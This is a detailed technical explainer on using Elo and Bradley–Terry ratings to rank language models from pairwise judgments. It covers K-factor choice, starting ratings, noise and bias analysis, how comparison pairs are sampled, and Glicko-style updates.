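# Elo ratings for language-model outputs: K-factor, starting ratings, pair sampling and what the scores mean

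## How Elo turns pairwise verdicts into ratings

The Elo rating system converts the results of one-on-one contests into a numerical rating for each competitor. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess player, developed it for the United States Chess Federation from 1959, and many other sports and games now use versions of it. AI researchers have also used it since 2021 to rank language models. In each contest, two models answer the same prompt, and a judge (a user, a hired rater or another language model) picks the better answer or declares a tie. Each verdict moves both models' ratings a little, and the gap between any two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other.

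Whoever runs the calculation has to choose how far one verdict moves a rating (the K-factor), what rating a competitor has before its first verdict (the starting rating), and which pairs the judges see.

### Why ask for comparisons

Marks out of ten require a fixed scale, and many things worth rating don't have one. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, pointed out that a single chess game has only three possible scores, and that a tournament total reflects only how a player did against the people who happened to enter. Chatbots present a similar problem. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched the public leaderboard of that name, argued that it is very hard to write a program that judges replies to open-ended questions, so evaluators typically have people compare pairs of replies instead.

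Marks also depend on the rater's habits. One rater gives a 7 where another gives a 5, and the same rater may drift over an afternoon. For *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number, then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both groups' errors the same way. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% among people who compared and 46% among people who estimated. For areas of circles, the rates were 6% and 18%. The comparing group also finished faster in all seven tasks.

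Direct comparison helped least with rating advertising taglines, the task closest to judging prose. People disagreed with one another in 29% of direct comparisons and 31% of scores converted into comparisons. A comparison also yields only one bit, while a mark out of 100 can take a hundred values. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons only when their error rate is low enough to make up for the lost detail.

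Unlike those human judges, language models may be more reliable when they score answers individually than when they compare them in pairs. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested answers containing distractor features, which are surface traits that a model judge favours but that do not make the answer better. The pairwise preference flipped in about 35% of cases and the absolute score in only 9%. Some evaluators now ask for both. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which concerns Elo estimates from model judges, instructs the judge to score each answer on every criterion before stating an overall preference.

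The competitor can be a whole model or a single output. Public leaderboards rate models. Each verdict concerns one conversation, and a model's rating pools verdicts from many conversations and many judges. The same arithmetic works for rating twenty drafts of one summary, with judges comparing two drafts at a time. A model can keep producing answers and collecting verdicts for months, but a draft gets new verdicts only if someone pays judges to look at it again.

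### The expected score and the 400-point scale

In 1959 the president of the American chess federation named a committee, chaired by Elo, to review the federation's rating system. Elo concluded that rating players is a measurement problem and that no system then in use treated it as one. The federation has used Elo's system since 1960, and FIDE, the world chess federation, adopted it in 1970.

At its centre is the expected score, E. Write D for a competitor's rating minus its opponent's. In the form that language-model evaluators use,

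E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With equal ratings, D is 0 and E is one half. With D = 400, E is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.909, which means odds of 10 to 1. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A win rate p corresponds to a gap of D = 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)). The table compares these results with the conversion table in FIDE's current rating regulations (2023).

| Win rate | Odds | Gap by the formula | Gap in FIDE's table |
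|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 55% | 1.22 to 1 | 35 | 36 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 70 | 72 |
| 64% | 1.78 to 1 | 100 | 102 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 191 | 193 |
| 90.9% | 10 to 1 | 400 | 383 (for 91%) |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 798 | 677 |

The top rows are the most useful for reading a leaderboard. A model that leads by 7 points should win 51 of every 100 comparisons.

FIDE's numbers differ because Elo used the normal distribution. He assumed that a player's performances vary around an average with a standard deviation of 200 points, and FIDE still publishes a table based on that distribution. The formula above uses the logistic curve, which is easier to work with. The two curves stay within a few points of each other until one side wins nearly every time.

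The 400 in the formula is based on an earlier American system by Kenneth Harkness, which divided players into classes 200 points wide. Elo kept that width because players were used to it. Course notes from the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) explain that dividing the rating gap by 400, twice the class width, gives a one-class gap an exponent of one half. The higher-rated player's win rate is then 76%, or about three in four.

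### One update by hand

After each verdict, both competitors' ratings change by the same rule:

R' = R + K(S − E)

Here R is the old rating, R' the new one, and S the actual score, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A competitor that does better than its rating predicted gains points, and an upset moves more points than an expected result. A single verdict can move a rating by at most K.

If models A and B both start at 1000, each has an expected score of 0.5. With K = 32, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points for winning the first comparison and B loses 16, leaving them at 1016 and 984. The gap is now 32 points, which raises A's expected score to 1/(1 + 10^(−0.08)) = 0.546. When B wins the second comparison, A loses 32 × 0.546 = 17.5 points and B gains 17.5, leaving A at about 998.5 and B at about 1001.5. Each model has won once, but B leads by about 3 points because its win came second.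 If the two verdicts had come in the opposite order, A would lead by the same margin.

With K = 4, the ratings go to 1002 and 998, A's expected score becomes 0.506, and B's lead after its win is about 0.05 points. Cutting K by a factor of 8 cut the lead by a factor of 64, because the lead in this example is very nearly 0.0029 × K². But a small K also makes the ratings slower to reflect a real difference between models. If A is much better and wins every comparison at first, opening a gap of 190 points takes eight straight wins with K = 32 and about 67 with K = 4.

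Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that too large a K makes a rating oversensitive to a few recent events, while too small a K makes it slow to follow a real change in play. Chess federations therefore choose K according to how fast they expect a player to change. In Elo's day, K ranged from 10 to 32. FIDE used 10 because its events were long and its players were settled. The American federation used 32 because over 80% of its tournaments were weekend events of six rounds or fewer and its players varied widely in skill.

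FIDE now uses three values of K. K is 40 for newcomers until they have completed events with at least 30 games, and also for juniors rated below 2300. It is 20 for other players below 2400, and permanently 10 once a player has reached 2400. FIDE calculates each newcomer's first rating from their results, rather than giving everyone the same starting number. It waits until the newcomer has played five games against rated opponents, then adds two imaginary draws against players rated 1800 before calculating the rating.

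### What stays fixed and what carries meaning

The two models' ratings in the example always added up to 2000 because both models used the same K. The two actual scores add up to 1, and so do the two expected scores, so with equal K the loser gives up exactly what the winner gains. With unequal K-factors, the total can change. If a chess newcomer with K = 40 beats an equally rated veteran with K = 10, the newcomer gains 20 points and the veteran loses 5, which adds 15 points to the pool.

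If all models have the same K and starting rating, the average rating never changes. With a starting rating of 1000, ten excellent models and ten terrible ones would both average 1000 if each group played only among itself, so the average doesn't show how good the models are.

A single Elo rating has no meaning on its own. Adding 500 to every rating leaves every gap D, and therefore every expected score, unchanged. Elo was explicit that only differences on the scale mean anything in terms of probability. The size of a point is also a convention. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019) points out that FIFA's football ratings use a scale factor of 600 where FIDE uses 400, so a 600-point gap between national teams stands for the same odds as a 400-point gap between chess players. A reader therefore can't determine which model is stronger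 by comparing a 1200 on one leaderboard with an 1100 on another.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The expected-score formula is an older statistical model in different units. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. In the Bradley–Terry model each competitor has one fixed, positive strength. If A's strength is a and B's is b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

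If a = 10^(R_A/400) and b = 10^(R_B/400), where R_A and R_B are the ratings of A and B, then dividing the top and bottom of a/(a + b) by a gives the Elo formula, 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The Elo model requires odds to multiply, which is a strong assumption. If A beats B three times for each loss, and B does the same to C, then A must beat C nine times for each loss. In Elo points, two gaps of 191 add up to a gap of 382. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic expected that when two successive gaps are both large, the true gap between the ends would be smaller than the sum. Because each competitor has only one rating, the model also cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

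Bradley–Terry is an assumption about how verdicts arise, while the Elo update is one procedure for estimating the strengths. Szczecinski and Djebbi derive the update from the Bradley–Terry model. The derivative of the natural logarithm of the latest verdict's probability with respect to A's rating is (S − E) × ln(10)/400. An Elo update therefore moves each rating in the direction that makes the latest verdict more probable, and K sets the size of the step. This is stochastic gradient descent with one verdict per step.

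The alternative is a Bradley–Terry fit, which takes the whole record at once and finds the strengths that make it most probable. With one win each, the probability of the record is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½, so the fit rates A and B equal, whichever won first. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call Bradley–Terry the batch form and Elo the online form, and "online Elo" is a convenient name for updating ratings one verdict at a time.

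### Ties

Elo kept the chess convention of counting a draw as half a point, so a tie gives S = ½. The expected score E is therefore the chance of winning plus half the chance of a tie. An E of 0.75 fits a model that wins 75 of 100 comparisons and loses 25, or one that wins 50 and ties 50. A tie still changes the ratings when they differ. If the second comparison in the example had been a tie, A would have lost 32 × (0.546 − 0.5), or about 1.5 points.

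The formula has no separate parameter for how often ties occur. Szczecinski and Djebbi showed that counting a tie as half a point amounts to assuming that a win has probability E², a loss (1 − E)², and a tie 2E(1 − E). Two equal competitors would then tie half the time. If judges call ties more or less often than these probabilities imply, the ratings can still match average scores, but they can't be used to calculate the share of outright wins.

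Evaluators treat ties differently. *Chatbot Arena*, a December 2023 update from LMSYS, which ran the leaderboard, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* excluded comparisons in which Anthropic's raters said they were unsure which reply was better. The choice changes the numbers a good deal. If A wins 40 comparisons, B wins 20 and 40 are ties, counting ties as half wins gives A a score of 60% and a 70-point lead. Excluding the ties gives A a score of two thirds and a 120-point lead.

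### From chess to language models

Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) is an early example of Elo scores for language models. Contractors chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn. The team randomised which model appeared as "A" and slowed the faster one down so that contractors could not tell the models apart by speed. From about 6,000 comparisons, the team built a table of win rates and fitted scores to it, rather than updating the scores after every verdict. The scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The team attributed this plateau to the judging rather than to equal capability, because the contractors had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. If that explanation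 is right, changing K would not have revealed the difference between the two largest models.

The 2022 paper again used Elo to rate models, and compared those ratings with scores for single replies. The scores came from a preference model, a language model that Anthropic trained on the same kind of verdicts to give each reply a number. A difference of one unit in this score equals about 174 Elo points, or 400/ln(10), because the preference model uses powers of e where Elo uses powers of 10. In principle, this puts models and single replies on the same scale. But when the team converted preference-model scores into Elo points during training, the results were well above the ratings calculated from human raters' verdicts. Much of the difference arose because the two measurements used different conversations.

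*Safe RLHF* (2023) followed Anthropic's procedure, with an initial score of 1200, to compare a model called Beaver-v3 with the earlier Alpaca-7B. Human raters put Beaver-v3 ahead on helpfulness by 364 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 89%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was 245 points, which corresponds to 80%.

Chatbot Arena published its first Elo ratings on 3 May 2023. Visitors chat with two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one. Zheng and colleagues, who noted that Anthropic had used Elo earlier, wanted a system that could rank a new model after relatively few trials and still work when there were too many models to compare every pair thoroughly. Their first table ranked nine models on 4,700 votes, from Vicuna-13B at 1169 to StableLM at 858, a gap that implies Vicuna-13B would win 86% of the time. The nine ratings average 999, about what one would expect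 if every model had started at 1000, because Elo updates conserve the total number of points.

Arena first used online Elo, the chess procedure. Chess players' strength changes over time, so recent games are better evidence than old ones, and a fixed K gives them more weight. Each update also needs only two current ratings and one result, which suits a federation that cannot easily recompute every rating from games played all over the world. LMSYS pointed out that neither reason applies to Arena. A language model with fixed weights does not get better or worse, so old verdicts are worth as much as new ones, and Arena has every vote on file. The group switched to a Bradley–Terry fit in December 2023.

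The assumption of a fixed competitor can also fail here, because a company may change a hosted model without notice while keeping its name. LMSYS therefore tries to tie each rating to a specific version. When it separated two versions of GPT-4 it had previously pooled, their ratings were 1201 and 1152. LMSYS could not yet tell whether voters really preferred the older version or whether the mix of users and opponents had changed between the two periods.

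## What theory says about the K-factor and the starting rating

When LMSYS moved Arena from online Elo to a Bradley–Terry fit, it removed the noise that a fixed K adds to every rating but lost some ability to track a model whose strength changes. For two models of constant strength, a few lines of algebra give both the size of that noise and the time it takes for a starting rating to stop mattering.

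### The update as a gradient step

If s = 400/ln(10), which is about 173.7 points, the expected score is E = 1/(1 + e^(−D/s)). This is the same curve as before, written with powers of e instead of powers of 10.

Szczecinski and Djebbi showed that the Elo update is a step along the slope of the latest verdict's log-probability. That slope is (S − E)/s for A's rating and −(S − E)/s for B's. If A wins (S = 1), the verdict had probability E, and an extra point for A raises E by about E(1 − E)/s, which raises ln E by about (1 − E)/s. If A loses (S = 0), the verdict had probability 1 − E, and the extra point lowers ln(1 − E) by about E/s.

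The size of the step is easiest to see in natural units, θ = R/s, where the slope is just S − E and the Elo update becomes

θ' = θ + (K/s)(S − E)

The step size is therefore K/s, or K × ln(10)/400. It is 0.006 at K = 1, 0.023 at K = 4 and 0.18 at K = 32. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that the logistic curve is the only one for which the Elo update exactly equals the gradient step. With the normal curve that Elo used, the update only approximates a gradient step, though in practice the difference is minor.

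A full Bradley–Terry fit adds up the slopes from all the verdicts, and at the best-fitting ratings they sum to zero. The slope from one verdict can't be zero, because S is 0 or 1 and E lies strictly between them. Even if two equal models already have exactly the right ratings, the next verdict moves each rating by K/2, in opposite directions. These changes would die away if the steps shrank as verdicts accumulated, but with a fixed K they don't, so a single run never settles on final ratings. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a leaderboard for AI agents, displays an online Elo value that changes with each vote, but its published rating is a full refit that doesn't depend on the order of the votes.

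### How much noise a fixed K leaves

Let the true gap between A and B be Δ, and let p be A's true win rate. One verdict changes the rating gap D by 2K(S − E), since whatever A gains B loses. Close to the true gap the expected-score curve is nearly straight, so E ≈ p + p(1 − p)(D − Δ)/s. Call the current error x = D − Δ. After one more verdict it is

x' = (1 − a)x + 2K(S − p), where a = 2Kp(1 − p)/s

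The first term shrinks the old error by a fraction a. The second adds a new random kick, which averages zero and has variance 4K²p(1 − p). In the long run the two effects balance, so the variance V of the error satisfies V = (1 − a)²V + 4K²p(1 − p). When a is small this reduces to 2aV = 4K²p(1 − p), and substituting for a gives

V = sK, so the standard deviation of the gap is √(173.7 × K)

The result does not depend on the win rate p, because a lopsided pair produces less random variation in each update but also a proportionally weaker pull back towards the true gap.

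| K | Standard deviation of the gap | Memory, in verdicts | Half-life of the starting gap | Chance that a 55% model ranks below its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 points | 695 | 240 verdicts | 0.4% |
| 4 | 26 points | 174 | 60 verdicts | 9% |
| 16 | 53 points | 43 | 15 verdicts | 25% |
| 32 | 75 points | 22 | 7 verdicts | 32% |

The memory and half-life columns are for an evenly matched pair. After 1,000 verdicts on that pair, the observed win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√1000, or 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points, so a Bradley–Terry fit estimates the rating gap with an error of about 11 points. Online Elo at K = 32 has an error of 75 points after the same 1,000 verdicts.

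The memory column explains the difference. Each new verdict multiplies the influence of all earlier ones by 1 − a, so a verdict from k comparisons ago counts (1 − a)^k times as much as the latest. Verdicts weighted this way carry about as much information as 2/a equally weighted ones. For an even pair, a is K/(2s), so the memory, 2/a, is 4s/K, or 695/K. At K = 32, the final gap is about as accurate as a fit to the last 22 verdicts, whether the run contained a thousand verdicts or a million.

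The last column concerns a pair in which A wins 55% of the time, a true lead of 35 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 75 points, the weaker model will be ahead at about 32% of possible stopping points. One loss by A can erase this lead. If the ratings show the correct 35-point gap when A loses, the gap shrinks by 2 × 32 × 0.55 = 35 points.

These results carry over to larger pools. *Stochastic analysis of the Elo rating algorithm in round-robin tournaments* (Zanco, Szczecinski and colleagues, 2022) applies the same straight-line approximation to a tournament in which everyone plays everyone. Its formulas imply that each competitor's rating has a variance of about sK/2. Because the errors in two ratings are roughly independent, the difference between them again has a variance of about sK. Szczecinski checked this on a simulated league of 30 players,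 repeated 200 times. With K averaging 20, the formula predicted a variance of 1,740 per rating and the simulation gave 1,762. At K = 60 the figures were 5,220 and 5,807, so the approximation somewhat underestimates the variance when K is large.

He also derives a rule of thumb from the formula, that one competitor should be declared better than another only if their ratings differ by at least √(sK), at which the confidence is about 84%. He mistakenly gives this gap as 90 points for K = 20; the formula gives 59. FIDE uses K = 10 for players at the top level, so the rule requires a gap of 42 points, but neighbours among the top 20 players in FIDE's March 2026 list were less than 20 points apart.

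### How the starting rating fades

The same recursion describes the effect of the starting ratings. Apart from the random kicks, each verdict multiplies the remaining starting error by 1 − a. For an even pair, that error halves every 240 verdicts at K = 1, every 60 at K = 4 and every 7 at K = 32. After 100 verdicts, 75% of it remains at K = 1, 31% at K = 4 and less than 0.01% at K = 32.

Rating errors shrink more slowly when a pair is uneven. If A wins 91% of the time, p(1 − p) is a third of its value for an even pair, and the half-life of an error at K = 32 rises from 7 verdicts to about 22. Most results go the way the ratings predict, so they do little to correct an error.

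No fixed K removes both kinds of error. To match the 11-point noise of a fit to 1,000 even games, K would have to be about 0.7. But with K that small, e^(−2), or 14%, of the starting error remains after 1,000 games, so a pair whose rating difference started 100 points off would still be 14 points off on average. Zanco and colleagues split the total squared error into a part left over from the start, which decays geometrically, and a random part, which builds up to a permanent level. Lowering K reduces that permanent level but makes the starting error decay more slowly.

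A starting error takes twice as many of a model's own comparisons to halve in a large pool as in an isolated pair. In an isolated pair, both ratings move after each verdict, and both movements narrow the gap. A model in a large pool meets many opponents whose errors are on average close to zero, so only its own movement helps. Szczecinski gives the time constant as 4s/K of a competitor's own games. For evenly matched opponents, this means a half-life of 482/K games, or about 15 games at K = 32 and 120 at K = 4.

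Slow movement away from the starting rating can be a serious limitation when rating single outputs, which seldom get many verdicts. If twenty drafts of a summary all start at 1000 and each gets 20 verdicts, about 89% of the starting position remains at K = 4, so the gaps between ratings are on average only 11% of the true gaps. At K = 32 they are about 60%. Giving every draft the same starting rating doesn't favour any of them, but it makes the predicted win rates far too close to 50%.

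A very small K also keeps all the ratings close to 1000 for many comparisons, so every expected score is close to one half, whoever the opponent is. Each win then adds about K/2 points and each loss subtracts about K/2, which amounts to ranking the drafts by wins minus losses. A draft that beat ten poor drafts will outrank one that won five of ten comparisons against the best drafts.

Starting ratings have had a lasting effect in FIFA's men's football ranking. When FIFA adopted an Elo-type system in 2018, it set each team's initial rating from its position in the old ranking. Szczecinski applied his convergence test to six years of matches under the new system and found that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not converged.

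### Spectral gap: how fast corrections spread

How quickly a pool recovers from bad starting ratings also depends on which models are compared. Comparing two models corrects only the difference between their rating errors. If both are rated 100 points too low, their predicted win rate against each other is already right, and no number of comparisons between the two will reveal the problem. Correcting it requires comparisons that involve other models.

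The spectral gap, λ, measures how well a comparison schedule does this in the worst case. Let q_ij be the probability that the next comparison is between models i and j, and let x_i be the error in model i's rating, with all the errors adding to zero. For any such pattern of errors, calculate

(sum over pairs of q_ij × (x_i − x_j)²) / (sum over models of x_i²)

The numerator is the average squared difference between the errors of the two models in the next comparison, and the denominator is the total squared error. The spectral gap λ is the smallest value this ratio can take, which occurs for the pattern of errors that the schedule is slowest to expose. (Equivalently, λ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph, with each link weighted by its q_ij.) If the pool consists of two groups that are never compared with each other, λ is zero, because no comparison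 can reveal an error that raises one whole group and lowers the other.

For models of similar strength, each comparison shrinks that slowest pattern by a fraction Kλ/(4s) on average. When all pairs among n models are equally likely, λ = 2/(n − 1). With two models, λ = 2, which gives the earlier formula. With 20 models, λ ≈ 0.105, and at K = 32 the half-life is about 143 comparisons in total, or 14 per model.

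Suppose the 20 models are split into two groups of ten. All pairs within a group are possible, only one pair links the groups, and each of the 91 possible pairs is equally likely. The spectral gap λ falls to 0.0019, and the half-life rises to about 8,100 comparisons, or roughly 810 per model. The ratings within each group would look sensible long before that, but the difference between the groups would still reflect the starting ratings. A leaderboard that compares new models mainly with each other, and rarely with old ones, is close to this arrangement. The organisers can raise λ by sampling the linking pairs more often.

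### A newcomer that starts 200 points too low

If a new model joins a pool of 19 correctly rated models at their average rating of 1000, the standard starting rating, but its true strength is 200 points higher, it will be underrated at first. Its predicted score against an average opponent is 50%, but it actually wins 76%. At K = 32, it gains an average of 32 × 0.26 = 8.3 points from its first comparison, and the gains shrink as its rating rises. If its opponents' ratings stay near 1000, it gains about 68 points in 10 comparisons and 100 in 17, and comes within 10 points of its true 200-point lead after about 80. At K = 4, it needs about 140 comparisons to get halfway to that lead and 660 to come within 10 points of it.

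These are averages. At K = 32 the noise in the newcomer's rating is about 53 points, so in any one run the rating could be well above or below them.

With equal K, every point the newcomer gains comes from an opponent, so the 20 models' ratings always total 20,000. Once the rating gaps are right, the newcomer stands at 1190 and the other 19 average 990. Each of them has lost about 10 points without getting any worse. Someone tracking one model's rating over several months would see a decline caused only by the newcomer's arrival. If the organisers later withdraw the newcomer, its 190 extra points leave the pool and the others still average 990.

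A uniform loss of 10 points wouldn't change the ranking, but the loss is uneven at first. Suppose two established models are equally good and only one has been compared with the newcomer. That model has lost 8.3 points on average and now ranks below the other. Later comparisons spread the loss across the pool at a speed that again depends on the spectral gap.

A larger K for newcomers, like FIDE's, reduces what established opponents pay, but an underrated newcomer then adds points to the pool.

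### What mathematicians have proved

The calculations above replace a curve with a straight line and treat errors as independent. Two recent papers avoid these shortcuts by studying online Elo as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state (here, the full list of ratings) depends only on the current one.

*An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) and *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (Cortez and Tossounian, 2026) both assume that each competitor has a single fixed strength, that expected scores depend only on differences in strength, and that pairs are drawn at random with fixed probabilities that don't depend on the current ratings. The first paper uses the Bradley–Terry model and allows any such probabilities as long as the comparison graph is connected. The second requires all pairs to be equally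 likely, but allows expected-score curves other than the logistic and scores between a win and a loss. Neither analysis covers adaptive pair sampling.

Cortez and Tossounian give the clearest result on starting ratings. They compare two runs of online Elo that start from different ratings with the same total and process the same pairs and verdicts in the same order. The distance between the two lists of ratings (the square root of the summed squared differences) never increases, and with probability one it shrinks to zero. The proof requires K to be below a limit of nearly 700 on the 400-point scale, and every K in normal use is below it. The starting total affects only the overall level of the ratings, not the gaps between them.

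They also prove that the distribution of the ratings converges exponentially fast to a single long-run distribution from any reasonable start. Recovering from a very bad start still takes time in proportion to the initial error, because no verdict can move a rating by more than K. At K = 32, a model that starts 2,000 points too low needs at least 63 comparisons to recover, even if it wins them all.

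The pair prove that the lasting error, measured as the average distance between ratings and true strengths, is at most of order √K when K is small. Dividing K by four should therefore halve the error, as it does in the table above. In their two-player simulations, the error followed the square-root law closely for small K and grew faster once K was large. At the largest K they simulated, equivalent to about 420 on the chess scale, the distribution of ratings for two equal players has two humps, one on each side of the true value. This is presumably because the latest result almost entirely determines the rating.

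Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti give explicit bounds that include the comparison graph. With n competitors, write η for the step size K/s, and let M be a limit on how far any rating can lie from the average, in natural units. In the long run:

- The average variance of a rating is at most 3e^(2M) × η/(λn).
- The average squared bias, meaning the squared difference between a rating's long-run mean and the true strength, is at most 4e^(4M) × η/(λn).

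Both bounds are proportional to K and rise when the graph has a bottleneck. They are very loose estimates of the actual error. For 20 models within 174 points of the average (M = 1), with all pairs equally likely and K = 32, the variance bound corresponds to a standard deviation of 242 points per rating, while the straight-line formula gives 53. The bias bound is 759 points, which is more than the limit M allows. The theorems are therefore useful for showing how error scales with K and λ, but the simpler formulas predict its size better.

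The limit M is artificial, because the proof needs a step that pulls ratings back whenever they exceed it, and hardly anyone includes that step in practice. In simulations without it, with 100 to 1,000 players whose true strengths lay within 174 points of the average, the largest rating stayed within about 304 points of the average over 50,000 matches. Cortez and Tossounian's later proof needs no limit. They show that ratings can in principle reach any value, but that the probability of extreme ratings falls exponentially.

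#### Averaging over the run

Much of the noise disappears if one averages the ratings over a long stretch of the run instead of reading off the last value. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove that, after an initial period that lets the starting ratings fade, the mean squared error of the averaged ratings is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(e^(4M)/(λn)) × (η + (ln n)²/(λt))

where t is the number of comparisons in the average. The second term in the last bracket vanishes as t grows. The first is the allowance for bias, and only a smaller K reduces it. If K shrinks in proportion to 1/t as the planned run gets longer, the whole error falls like 1/t. For a well-connected comparison graph this matches the best guarantees for a full Bradley–Terry fit, up to logarithmic factors.

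With two models, successive values of the gap are strongly correlated, because each differs from the last by a single update. Allowing for that correlation, the average of an evenly matched pair's gap over t comparisons has a standard deviation of about 2s/√t, which does not depend on K. Over 1,000 comparisons this is 11 points, the same as for the full fit. Averaging a run at K = 32 therefore recovers nearly all the information in the verdicts, even though the run's last value is uncertain by 75 points. The average must cover many times the memory length and leave out the early comparisons.

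#### Biased ratings, correct average win rates

Averaging can't remove the bias, which arises because the expected-score curve bends. Suppose A is truly better than B. Adding 50 points to A's lead raises its expected score by less than removing 50 points lowers it. If the gap fluctuated evenly around its true value, A's average expected score would be too low, so A would win more often than predicted and its rating would drift upwards. The drift stops only when the average gap is somewhat too large.

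For two models, Elo overstates the lead by approximately (p − ½) × K points on average, where p is the stronger model's win probability. A true lead of 200 points is estimated at about 208 on average when K = 32, and about 201 when K = 4. A 35-point lead is overstated by less than 2 points even at K = 32. The bias grows with K and the noise with √K, but at ordinary settings the noise is many times larger. Cortez and Tossounian had to use a K equivalent to almost 350 to make the bias visible in a plot.

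Although the ratings are biased, both papers prove that the predicted win rates are correct on average. In the long run, a model's average expected score against its usual mix of opponents equals its true average score. The reason is almost bookkeeping. Over any run, the change in a model's rating is K times the sum of all its S − E. Dividing by K and by the number of comparisons gives

average S − average E = (final rating − starting rating) / (K × number of comparisons)

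If a model climbs from 1000 to 1100 over 500 comparisons at K = 4, its average score was 5 percentage points higher than the ratings predicted. At K = 32, the same climb would mean a difference of 0.6 percentage points. As long as the rating stays within a limited range, this difference tends to zero as the number of comparisons grows.

This identity holds even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, so a good match between predicted and actual averages is weak evidence that the model is right. Suppose three language models form a cycle, where A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. If all three pairs are equally common, the ratings stay close to equal, and each model's predicted and actual average win rates are both 50%. But the predicted win rate within each pair is also about 50%, when the actual rate is 0% or 100%.

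Win rates predicted from rating gaps can be too extreme even when the Bradley–Terry model is right, because a large observed gap is often partly luck. In Szczecinski's simulated league, the scale that best predicted results from the noisy ratings was 1.13 times the nominal scale when K averaged 20, and 1.45 times when K was 60. With the scale 1.45 times as large, a 100-point lead means a win rate of 60% instead of 64%.

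### When strengths change

If strengths never change, these results all favour a smaller K, provided there are enough verdicts to erase the starting ratings. A fixed K makes sense only if strengths change. *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains* (2026) extends Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti's analysis to that case. A smaller K reduces the bias but makes the ratings slower to follow the changes, and the error bound is smallest when K is proportional to the square root of the rate of change. If strengths change a hundred times more slowly, K should be about ten times smaller. For a model with frozen weights and a stable group of judges, the rate is zero, so no positive K is optimal.

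The same paper proves that, after a long enough initial period, time-averaged ratings come close to the time-average of the true ratings. For a frozen model, that average is its true rating. If a company replaces a hosted model halfway through the period and keeps the name, the average falls between the true ratings of the two versions and may not describe either one accurately.

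## What theory offers in place of a fixed K-factor

For a model with frozen weights, a large fixed K keeps the rating permanently noisy, while a small one makes the starting rating's influence fade slowly. Starting with a large K and reducing it as verdicts accumulate is the smallest change to online Elo that addresses both problems.

### A K that shrinks

A running average shows how fast K should fall. To average a stream of numbers, one moves the current average 1/n of the way towards the nth number, and every number ends up with the same weight. In a large pool, a comparison with an evenly matched opponent corrects a fraction K/(4s) of the error in a model's rating, where s is 173.7 points as before. Setting that fraction to 1/n gives

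K = 4s/n = 695/n

for the model's nth comparison. K is then 32 at the 22nd comparison, 4 at the 174th and 0.7 at the 1,000th. If two models meet only each other, both ratings move, so K should be half as large. After 1,000 verdicts on an even pair, the error in the gap is then about 11 points, the same as for a full fit.

The first few steps are far too big, since a newcomer would gain 347 points from its first win. Using K = 695/(n + m) makes them smaller. With m = 20, K starts at 33, and after N comparisons m/(N + m) of the starting error remains, which is 17% after 100 comparisons and 2% after 1,000. In effect, the starting rating counts as m comparisons. FIDE's sequence of 40, 20 and 10 is a coarse schedule of this kind, but it stops at 10 because chess players' strength keeps changing.

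A shrinking K can also make early errors persist. In the pool of 20 models split into two groups of ten and joined by a single pair, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million under the 695/n rule reduces the error in the gap between the groups by only about 12%, because K falls faster than corrections can spread through that pair. In a well-connected pool, the same increase would reduce the error about a thousandfold. It is safer to keep K moderate and average the ratings over the run, as Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti did.

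### Glicko: steps that depend on uncertainty

Counting a model's comparisons ignores how much anyone knows about its opponents. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, considered it Elo's fundamental weakness that all ratings count as equally precise. The Glicko system, which Glickman invented in the mid-1990s, therefore stores two numbers per competitor: a rating R and a rating deviation RD, roughly the standard error of R. Glickman, in *GLICKO-BOOST*, gives the update formulas. For a single comparison they reduce to:

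- g = 1/√(1 + 3 × RD_opp²/(π²s²)), where RD_opp is the opponent's deviation
- E = 1/(1 + 10^(−gD/400))
- 1/RD'² = 1/RD² + g²E(1 − E)/s²
- R' = R + (RD'² × g/s)(S − E)

The last line is the Elo update with K replaced by RD'² × g/s. The factor g is below 1 and gives less weight to results against opponents whose ratings are uncertain.

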